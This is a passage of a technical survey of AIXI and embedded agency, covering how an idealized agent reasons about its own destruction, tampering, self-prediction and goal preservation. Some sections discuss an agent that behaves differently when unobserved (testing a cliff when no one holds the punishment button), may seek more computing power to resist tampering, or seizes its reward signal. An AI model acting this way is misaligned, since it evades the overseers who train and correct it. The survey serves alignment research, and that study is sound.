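Under the standard definition, AIXI can consider an end to its percepts, because some of the programs run forever without producing further output. Bensinger at first argued that it could not. His better argument is that programs that stop producing output are always at a disadvantage. If a program fits everything AIXI has seen and then halts when the anvil falls, deleting the halting instruction leaves a shorter program that fits the same data and keeps producing output. In the dialogue, he compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut in unlikely ways while trying to make toast. This person might expect another injury, but would hardly conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

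The defender answers that a permanent blank is not always a strange prediction, since a Solomonoff inductor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 might well predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger grants the example but points out that AIXI's experience up to the edge of a cliff won't look like a countdown, because every earlier punishment will have ended and every earlier run of zeros will have been followed by a 1.

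This argument considers only which program is shorter, but AIXI's choice also depends on how much shorter it is. Suppose the best program in which the anvil is fatal is 5 bits longer than the best one in which it is harmless. If we ignore all other programs, AIXI gives death a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. Suppose it also expects a reward of 0.5 in each of the next 100 cycles, a total of 50. Dropping the anvil is then worthwhile only if AIXI expects to gain more than about 1.6 in extra reward if it survives. AIXI can therefore think death is unlikely and still avoid it, if it has little to gain from the experiment. With a gap of 30 bits, however, an expected gain of 0.00000005 would be enough.

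Nobody has calculated the gap for a realistic history. One specialist estimated AIXI's initial probability of dying at time t as about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. He thought suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but he had no proof and said the question deserved one.

### Training with warning rewards

If AIXI isn't wary enough of dangers such as anvils at first, perhaps its engineers can train it to avoid them. The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests having a human watch AIXI and adjust its rewards, lowering them a little as it lifts the anvil and raising them as it moves away from a volcano. After eight dangers where its reward fell as it got closer, AIXI should easily predict that the same will happen with a ninth.

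Bensinger gives three reasons why this might fail. AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, so it would ignore any danger it expected them to overlook. It would also learn to expect small, brief punishments, which might not stop it from jumping off a cliff if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. Finally, it would notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and might test the cliff edge when nobody is around.

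Larger punishments would help deter the jump, but Bensinger estimates that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn before its horizon. For an agent with 100 cycles left and a maximum reward of 1 per cycle, that is a punishment of about 100, and avoiding it might dominate the agent's behavior. Some jobs also require working near danger, so a robot that rescues mountain climbers can't simply stay away from cliffs.

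Another proposal in the dialogue is to put AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body is destroyed. Bensinger expects such a belief to cause other delusions. If AIXI were free to test the belief, it might also discover that the belief was false.

The anonymous specialist was more hopeful. He noted that adults teach children about danger with punishments and some deception, and suggested that AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager because it explores no more than its beliefs justify. He saw AIXI's lack of guaranteed near-optimal behaviour as an advantage here, since an agent with that guarantee has to explore more. But he conceded that AIXI might be very hard to keep under control in practice over long periods.

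Bensinger's point about unsupervised tests seems strongest against warnings that depend on a human with a button, because AIXI would be right to conclude that the edge itself doesn't hurt. It has less force against the defender's other proposal, which is to do small, reversible damage to the hardware. For example, holding a magnet to a fuse could slow the right arm, and the arm would slow down whether or not anybody was watching. This training only works if AIXI learns how its computer affects its movements, and Christiano thought that learning too much about this would cause a different failure.

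### Existential despair

Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, considers an agent that runs some approximation of AIXI on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire brings in its percepts and another carries out its actions. The agent has worked out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. It can then explain its percepts in two ways:

- **The control model:** the agent's outputs determine the signals on the outgoing wire, and everything else follows the laws of physics.
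- **The spectator model:** everything follows the laws of physics, including the outgoing wire, and the agent's outputs are ignored.

Both models predict the same percepts, because the computer in the box is a physical object and does produce those outputs. They differ only in what they predict would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The control model has to specify where the outputs enter the physical world, which Christiano supposes takes about 10,000 bits. The spectator model doesn't need those bits, so the universal prior gives it about 2^10,000 times as much weight.

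In the spectator model, all actions lead to the same reward, so the model doesn't affect which action the agent picks. The control model doesn't settle the choice either, because many strange models are also much shorter than it. In Christiano's example of a strange model, the agent's outputs are usually ignored, but sending one particular 19-bit string earns a large reward. The agent sends the string, gets nothing, and moves on to a similar model with a different string. Christiano intended the example to be silly, but he expected the real behaviour to be just as arbitrary. He considered self-destruction a mild failure by comparison.

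In the anvil argument, AIXI can't grasp that a computer determines its actions, but here it does grasp this and concludes that its choices make no difference. Christiano recognized the conflict and wrote that the anvil argument would apply again to an agent that accepted the control model. Being unsure which model is right wouldn't help, since the spectator model gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

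#### Are actions free?

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the failures of embedded AIXI, objected in a comment on Christiano's essay that AIXI doesn't treat actions the way it treats percepts. Hutter's environment programs receive the actions as input, so they don't need any bits to generate them. As long as AIXI sees its arm do what it chose, "the arm follows the input" explains the movement perfectly. Wyeth thinks it is also shorter than any physical explanation. An earlier comment gives the simple case of a device that repeats the agent's outputs back to it. "Copy the input" is a very short program, while a program that ignores the input has to produce the whole complicated sequence some other way.

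Christiano had answered the earlier comment by pointing out that a simulation of the physical universe already includes the agent's computer, so the outputs appear on the wire without any extra bits. This seems to answer Wyeth's objection in part. A program that receives the actions as input needs no bits to specify which actions the agent took, but the control model must still specify where they enter the world. That takes almost no bits with the repeating device but could take many in a universe with detailed physics.

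Exact AIXI has some protection from despair because it is uncomputable. No program can reproduce its choices in every situation, so a spectator model might eventually predict a movement that AIXI didn't choose, and would then lose all its weight. An approximation that runs on a real computer lacks this protection, since a spectator model could predict all its choices correctly.

Christiano thought an approximation might escape for another reason. It could check the control model against nearly every signal on the outgoing wire, but it couldn't simulate its own computer fast enough to check the spectator model against more than a few. It might then treat the unchecked signals as unexplained and count them against the spectator model. He warned against relying on this, because a better reasoner would generalize from the signals it had checked, and an agent that could watch its own circuits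 would have more direct evidence for the spectator model.

Wyeth also argues that models in which actions don't matter cancel out, because they add the same amount to the expected reward of every action. This is true of the spectator model, as Christiano had said, but it is harder to show for the strange models. A commenter on the essay suggested that for every model that rewards a certain string, there is an equally simple one that punishes it. But if a strange model needs only 100 bits more than the spectator model, it has 2^9,900 times the weight of the control model, and the rewards and punishments would have to cancel almost perfectly for the control model to affect the choice of action. The universal prior doesn't guarantee such a balance. Wyeth's conclusion is therefore well supported only if the control model's penalty is much smaller than 10,000 bits.

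### What AIXI does after someone changes its actions

Wyeth's objection to Christiano applies while AIXI's movements match its choices. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about what would happen if they didn't match. Hutter insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. Wyeth wondered whether AIXI could discover that its thinking is physical the same way humans did, by putting electrodes in a brain and seeing behaviour change. They eventually realized that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

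Choosing the best policy at the start determines what AIXI does after any history that it could produce itself. It doesn't determine what AIXI does after an off-policy history, one that contains actions AIXI would not have chosen. There are two natural ways to fill the gap:

- **The recording version** accepts the actions in its record and chooses the best action from there. Wyeth compares it to someone who has watched a friend play a video game badly and is then handed the controller. The friend's poor choices are no evidence about the rules of the game.
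- **The recomputing version** ignores its recorded actions. It goes back through its percepts, works out what it would have done at each step, and treats those choices as its past actions.

If π is AIXI's policy, the recomputing version's action at step t is

a\*ₜ = π(a\*₁e₁ … a\*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

where each earlier a\* comes from the same formula. The recalculation makes an approximation slower by a factor of about t, but it still settles on an answer in the limit.

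#### An example of tampering

Suppose AIXI controls an arm that can pull a left lever, which gives a reward of 1, or a right lever, which gives 0. It has already learned this and always chooses left. In cycles 11 and 12, engineers hold a magnet next to its computer, and the magnet changes "left" to "right" before the action is recorded.

| Cycles | Magnet | AIXI's untampered choice | Recorded action and movement | Reward |
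|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | absent | left | left | 1 |
| 11–12 | present | left | right | 0 |

The recording version has a history of ten lefts and two rights. The rule "left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0" fits all twelve cycles, so this version has no reason to attribute the lost reward to the magnet. It assumes that it will choose left from now on, with or without a magnet nearby.

The recomputing version has a history of twelve lefts, the last two of which went wrong, so the lever rule alone no longer fits. One simple rule that fits is that a magnet next to the computer reverses the arm. This version therefore has a reason to keep away magnets and perhaps other things that might disturb the computer.

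One of the anonymous specialists had described much the same idea. If one action starts to have the effect of another after time 718, that is just a different environment, which AIXI's hypotheses already include as long as some program can compute the change. The specialist assumed that AIXI would still believe it had taken the original action, which is true of the recomputing version but not of the recording version.

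#### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved a general form of this claim. Let f be a tampering rule, which gives the probability of each actual action when the agent has chosen some action. Let μ be the true environment. Define μᶠ as an environment that first applies f to the actions it receives and then behaves like μ. For every sequence of percepts e₁…eₜ,

P(e₁…eₜ when f alters the actions of recomputing AIXI in μ) = P(e₁…eₜ when ordinary AIXI acts freely in μᶠ)

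The proof works because the recomputing version's choices depend only on its percepts. Changing one of its actions can affect later choices only by changing what it perceives. The percepts are therefore the same whether the change happens inside the agent or in the environment. For example, if a magnet reverses the arm in a random quarter of cycles, an agent that chooses left gets its reward with probability ¾, just as it would in a game where the left button works three times out of four.

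The two agents also have the same expected total reward. If f and μ are both computable, μᶠ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI deals with tampering as well as it would deal with the environment μᶠ. AIXI is still vulnerable to the traps and failures of exploration that affect it in any environment.

Wyeth's argument about the anvil is less formal than the theorem. Before letting AIXI control anything powerful, engineers would show it data about the outside world and interfere with its computer in harmless ways. AIXI would learn that the interference follows the laws of physics. It could then predict that an anvil would cause permanent interference and possibly zero reward forever. It would never believe that the computer produces its choices, only that some physical events come between its choices and its movements.

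This gives Wyeth another answer to Christiano. AIXI's actions are hard to predict with certainty from physics, but recomputing its choices gives them exactly. Hypotheses in which those choices control the arm should therefore gain weight while the computer is working properly and lose weight when somebody interferes.

#### What remains unproved

The theorem doesn't show that harmless tampering would teach AIXI enough about anvils. That depends on how much weight the universal prior gives to the relevant programs, which is also the unknown in Bensinger's argument about death. The recomputing version also relies on a correct memory of its percepts, so the theorem doesn't cover damage that alters that memory.

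Another difficulty is that a real system would only approximate its past choices when it recomputed them, and the results could change as it got more computing power. Suppose it chose "right" on Monday, but on Tuesday, with a faster processor, it calculates that it would have chosen "left". To the system, this mismatch looks just like tampering. Wyeth suggested that such an agent might conclude that more computing power protects it from tampering, and try to acquire more. He could not prove this, because the approximations may not converge stably.

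He was also unsure whether the agent could learn about its own computer just by observing that computers exist, or only by noticing interference. Other researchers have redesigned the agent so that it predicts its own actions or can include itself among its hypotheses.

### Death as lost probability

In the discussion so far, AIXI imagines its destruction as an endless series of bad percepts. The percepts could also stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability missing from AIXI's semimeasure as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For an environment ν, the probability of death at step t is

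L = 1 − Σ ν(eₜ | history, aₜ), summed over all possible percepts eₜ

An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to, so the interaction ends.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. Under the standard formula, lost probability and a state with a reward of 0 both add nothing to expected reward. AIXI therefore acts as if death has a value of 0, although its definition doesn't explicitly assign death that value.

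Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 each. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't normally change what an agent prefers, because every option loses the same amount. Here the agent that lives loses 1 ten times, while the agent that dies has no rewards to subtract from. If death were an ordinary state with its own reward, the agent that dies would also lose 1 ten times. Dying would then be worth −10, and the agent would still choose to live.

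Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment, avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death when some other action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Designers could therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one by shifting its reward range from [0, 1] to one such as [−2, −1].

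AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can only learn while it is alive. Suppose it starts with equal weights on a safe environment and one that kills it with probability ½ at every step. After surviving ten steps, it assigns the dangerous environment a probability of 1/1,025, even if that environment is the true one and AIXI has just been lucky. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its present course falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true chance is.

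AIXI may expect to live forever and still consider some untried actions fatal. A program that stops when an anvil hits the computer predicts years without anvils as well as its rivals do, so it loses no weight to them over those years. But this doesn't establish that AIXI would consider anvils fatal. The result about avoiding death covers an agent that already knows which actions are fatal.

### Lost probability as ignorance

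In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether lost probability should be interpreted as a chance of death. No algorithm can identify and remove every program that stops producing output, so AIXI's hypotheses include such programs. One of these might describe a world that ends, or it might be a poor predictor that stops making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death.

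Another proposal is to treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. If a predictor gives 0 a probability of 60% and 1 a probability of 20%, the remaining 20% could be divided between them in any way, so the true probability of a 0 might be anything from 60% to 80%. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with no weights for how likely each one is.

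An agent needs some way to calculate expected utility from such a set. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility u is

∫ ν(u > b) db, from b = 0 to infinity

where ν(u > b) is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to outcomes with a utility above b. When part of the probability is missing, the integral values that part at the worst outcome still possible.

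This removes the reversal in the ten-step example. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent knows nothing about its ten rewards after the supposedly fatal action, so the worst possible total is 0, compared with 5 for the other action. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these totals to −10 and −5. The agent makes the same choice both times because both totals fall by the same amount.

When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no reward, so the Choquet integral gives the same values as the standard formula. Wyeth and Hutter therefore recover ordinary AIXI as a special case. Their version also allows any continuous utility function instead of a sum of rewards, and they prove that an optimal policy exists. They obtain slightly better computability results for the Choquet integral than for ordinary expected utility.

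Under the death reading, designers can assign any utility to a history that ends, so an agent could prefer dying at some point to every possible way of continuing. The Choquet integral can't express that preference, because it never values an unknown future above its worst case.

The two readings can also recommend different actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a ½ probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 has a value of 1, while always taking action 2 has a value of ⅔ by the standard formula, so an agent that treats lost probability as death with a value of 0 chooses action 1.

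On the ignorance reading, the answer depends on which rewards are possible. If a reward of 0 is possible, action 2 is still worth ⅔. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. The agent then takes action 2 every time. If the lost probability really was a chance of death, the agent has a 50% chance of dying at each step.

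## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

An agent that is part of the world it models has to predict its own behaviour. AIXI cannot do this, because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. Researchers have redesigned it in several ways so that it can, but each redesign has a drawback, and none explains how an agent with limited computing power should reason about changes to itself.

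An embedded agent can also be endangered by its own parts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a subroutine that becomes powerful and works against the agent's goals.

### Why AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on its list of hypotheses, so the list includes no world with AIXI in it. Adding harder environments could bring in such a world, but the best agent for the longer list would be a new agent, usually one too hard to compute for that list to include a world containing it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

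They give an exception from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some step t or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until a defection seems imminent and then defect forever. That policy is also of this kind, so each player can have a correct hypothesis about the other.

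Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this arrangement. Once both players are defecting, the best response to an opponent who might be playing tit-for-tat may be to cooperate once and see whether cooperation resumes, but no policy on the enlarged list does that. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general problem of finding a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. This became known as the grain of truth problem, and for 22 years researchers knew only small examples of such classes.

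### Joint AIXI

The most direct redesign stops treating actions as a special kind of input. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which views its history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts and predicts it with the universal prior M. After action aₜ, the probability of percept eₜ is

M(a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) / M(a₁e₁ … aₜ)

Joint AIXI uses these probabilities to plan as AIXI does. But its programs have to produce the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so a program gains weight when it predicts those actions correctly.

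As a result, considering an action changes what joint AIXI believes about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. In one, the agent presses a button with probability 90% and gets a reward of 1 whether it presses or not. In the other, it presses with probability 10% and gets 0 either way. Ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses and 0.1 if it doesn't, so it presses, even though pressing doesn't affect the reward in either world. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, whereas causal decision theory counts only what the action causes.

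#### The copy environment

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in an environment where each percept is a reward equal to the action just taken. If the agent chooses 1, 0, 0, 1, its history is 11 00 00 11. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule quickly. If "return the input" is a 10-bit program, AIXI will give the true percept a probability of one half or less no more than 10 times, whatever actions it takes.

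Joint AIXI has no such limit, because "return the input" accounts only for the percepts, and something also has to generate the actions. If a program can generate them, Solomonoff's error bound applies to the full sequence and joint AIXI learns the rule. The same is true if the actions are fair coin flips. But Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that there is an uncomputable sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, yet the universal prior's probability for the repeated bit keeps dropping below some fixed level under 1. If an adversary chooses joint AIXI's actions to match that sequence, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that its percepts will repeat its actions.

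Normalization fixes this by rescaling the percepts' probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that after action 1, the prior assigns probability 0.60 to percept 1, 0.01 to percept 0, and the remaining 0.39 to no percept at all. Rescaling raises the 0.60 to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalization, the probability of the true percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, even if an adversary picks the actions.

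The original version therefore never comes to expect the wrong percept in the copy environment. The probability missing from its predictions goes to programs that stop producing output. If we read this missing probability as a chance of death, joint AIXI would repeatedly see a non-negligible risk of dying in a world with no dangers.

The theorem gives no bound on how many mistakes the agent makes before it learns, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random environments. They also mention a different mixture, in which only the percepts change the weights of the hypotheses. This mixture gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives that series, which is enough to learn the copying rule whatever actions the agent takes. They don't work out how an agent using this mixture would behave.

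They also leave open whether joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions. In the copy environment, action 1 always gives more reward. If joint AIXI eventually settled on it, a program could generate the whole history, and the error bound would guarantee that joint AIXI learns. To fail, it would have to keep returning to action 0 in a pattern that no program can produce. That seems unlikely in such a simple world, but joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than its hypotheses, and nobody has proved that those choices avoid such patterns.

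### Reflective oracles

Another approach makes the agent no harder to compute than its hypotheses. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle. A query names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The rules for programs that output 0 or 1 are:

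- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p, it answers no.
- Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose at random.

The third rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the third rule then allows any answer. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle has to flip a fair coin here.

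The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats the probability of a 1 as some number from 0.3 to 0.5. This turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that a limit-computable one exists. Their procedure lists all possible queries and looks for rough answers to the first k. It checks the answers for consistency by running the programs involved for k steps. If the answers pass, it adds another query and refines them; if no refinement works, it backtracks. There are only finitely many rough answers at each stage, so each stage eventually settles. Because the oracle gives some answers at random, nobody can use it to decide which programs halt.

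#### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used the oracle to define reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce. Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's mixture of these hypotheses is itself one of them, and that a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. To choose between two actions, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ plus half the difference in their values. If left is worth 0.7 and right is worth 0.5, that probability is 0.6. The oracle reports that it is above ½, so the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal. The agent therefore never has to determine whether two values are exactly equal, which no program can do in general.

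Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents as powerful as itself, including copies. Unlike exact AIXI, it is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would approach self-improvement. It also keeps one premise of the anvil argument, because its formula takes the agent's actions as inputs and assumes the best choice at every later step.

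### Agents that predict one another

Reflective oracles also solve the grain of truth problem. In matching pennies, two players each pick a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. A predictable player can lose every round, so in the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy), both choose at random with equal odds.

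In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) consider players who know the rules of a repeated game and give some weight to every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out. They prove that if each player acts optimally on these beliefs, play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing almost at random, which is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomize.

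In 2001 the game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that such learning is almost always impossible. If the rewards change by tiny random amounts, the two sides of the coin almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then stop randomizing, and each becomes exploitable if the other learns to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues escape this result because their rewards must be computable and because the oracle affects the players' beliefs. The oracle fills in the probabilities of programs that never finish, which can make the two values exactly equal.

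Knowing the rules is essential. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but with a dogmatic prior, each player can believe that any change of policy leads to hell. Neither then learns to play better, even though both have a grain of truth.

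Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent using it draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that some limit-computable agents of this kind learn to respond well to one another in every computable game. For any small ε, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The agents don't need to know at first that other players exist. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee doesn't protect an agent from traps.

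These results require all players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for unrelated agents, but they consider it more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own later choices instead of assuming they will be optimal. It holds one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it calculates the reward it would expect if its later actions followed its self-predictions, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

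Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 4 or step onto a narrow bridge. On the bridge, a careful step earns 10 and a careless one earns 0. AIXI values the bridge at 10 and goes. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 30% chance that it will step carefully, it values the bridge at 3 and stays. Once on the bridge, it would choose the careful step, so its prediction may be wrong, but it never finds out because it stays away. The random exploration that Kim and Lee added to Self-AIXI would give it the missing evidence.

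The original argument for Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's own policy was in the class of policies it considers, but included no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to supply one. They did not prove another assumption, about how the agent behaves after histories it would not have produced. Self-AIXI also treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it cannot learn about one from the other.

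### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent is independent of its environment. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other copy gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends defection, because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's and defecting yields more whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. It may also cooperate with a player that isn't identical. If it expects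 the other player to match its choice with probability s, cooperating has an expected value of 3s and defecting has an expected value of 5 − 4s, so it cooperates when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior leads to this kind of reasoning without any special assumption. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of it takes those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to reuse them, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The prior therefore favours universes with similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

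They define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if they have a grain of truth, which reflective oracles again provide. Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation. A player that always defects gets no direct evidence about what its copy would do if the player cooperated, so a mistaken belief about this can last forever. The cooperative result also depends on accepting evidential reasoning, since a causal decision theorist can agree with every prediction these agents make and still regard cooperation as a mistake.

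### Letting the environment compute the agent

All these designs still have an agent that receives percepts and selects actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that structure in two steps. They first place the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can read and rewrite both, while an outside machine still runs the code. They then remove the outside machine, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. The agent becomes a string of bits that changes over time according to the laws of its world, and its value is

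V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ

Here πₜ is the state of those bits at time t, ρ is our best model of the universe, u is a utility function and γₜ is a discount. The only choice is the initial program π₁, which must fit within a fixed number of bits, and the formula contains no "max" over actions. The optimal agent is the program with the highest value.

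Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The designer fills a small square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders. If ρ correctly describes anvils, the same calculation would reject a program that crushed its own computer.

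This framework covers death, tampering and limited computing power, but it leaves the hard part to the designer, who has to know ρ and search through the possible programs. The boundary between agent and environment may also disappear after the first step. Because the framework makes so few assumptions, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence. They set aside more radical departures from AIXI, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism.

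Orseau and Ring also point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in every environment. For any program, some environment checks for that code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other program a reward of 1.

### Can AIXItl bargain with someone who reads its code?

Environments that single out one program may seem unfair. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares (2014) tried to construct a fairer case, in which the other party cares about an agent's code but does not single out AIXItl. A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another agent, Omega, has cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory plainly contain a program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next step and do nothing else. A short program written for this game makes the trade every time.

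If Rob runs AIXItl, he never gets the $100, however often the game repeats. AIXItl controls only the register that holds its output, so it cannot rewrite the registers that hold its program. Soares concludes that AIXItl can no longer be called superior to all programs within the same limits once it is inside the environment. A commenter replied that Hutter's theorem never covered all such programs, since it counts only the reward that a rival can provably earn.

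In Soares's second game, Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with 0 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long computation that heats his hardware. If Omega defects, both get 1. Suppose Omega defects whenever Rob's hardware heats up. A sensible agent would keep its hardware cool and get 2, but AIXItl runs a vast number of programs in every cycle and cannot stop, so it heats up and gets 1. Another commenter suggested that Rob could run hot all the time and usually cooperate, so that Omega could learn nothing from his temperature. That could help if Omega revises its rule, but not if it has committed to it.

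One could connect AIXItl's output to its program registers. Soares objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl and that the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. Nobody could be sure that the next program would have a model of its environment, and whether an agent should trust a successor it has written is a further question. A commenter suggested that it would be safer to run each of AIXItl's outputs as a temporary program and then restore AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then fill the registers as Omega requires, although something could still damage the backup.

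Wyeth thinks the problem has received too much attention. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no code to read, and any failure depends on how somebody approximates it. He also thinks such situations almost never occur. If an adversary cares only about what an agent will do, it will usually have to simulate the agent, and an agent that knows it may be in a simulation has a reason to act well whether or not it is in one. People would do badly at Omega's test too. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, the patient could do little more than choose what to think about.

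Soares had conceded that his games might seem improbable, and his argument about AIXItl as Hutter defined it is hard to dispute. The comparison with brain scans is less convincing, since software is much easier to read than a brain. Wyeth more usefully suggests giving an approximation of AIXI some control over its own thinking. An inner program would choose which computations an outer workspace runs and would observe the results, so its thoughts would be a kind of action. Such an agent could learn to stay cool in the second game if the inner program needed little computation. It could satisfy Omega in the first game only if the workspace included all eight registers that Omega inspects.

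## Would an idealized agent change its own goals or seize its reward signal?

An idealized agent will keep its goals if it judges the future by its present goals and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. An agent that doesn't do both may change them. But an agent whose goal is to receive high rewards can keep that goal and still take control of its reward signal. Whether it does depends largely on where it thinks its rewards come from.

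### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. For example, a robot whose goal is to sort letters would sort fewer of them if it switched to another goal, so judged by its current goal, the switch would be a mistake.

This argument rests on two assumptions, that the robot judges the future by its present standard and that it correctly predicts its own later behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which either assumption can fail. In the model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. A utility function here gives every history a score between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues assume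 that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one does. They also count accidents as modifications, so a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its policy.

They define three ways to value an action a after a history h:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
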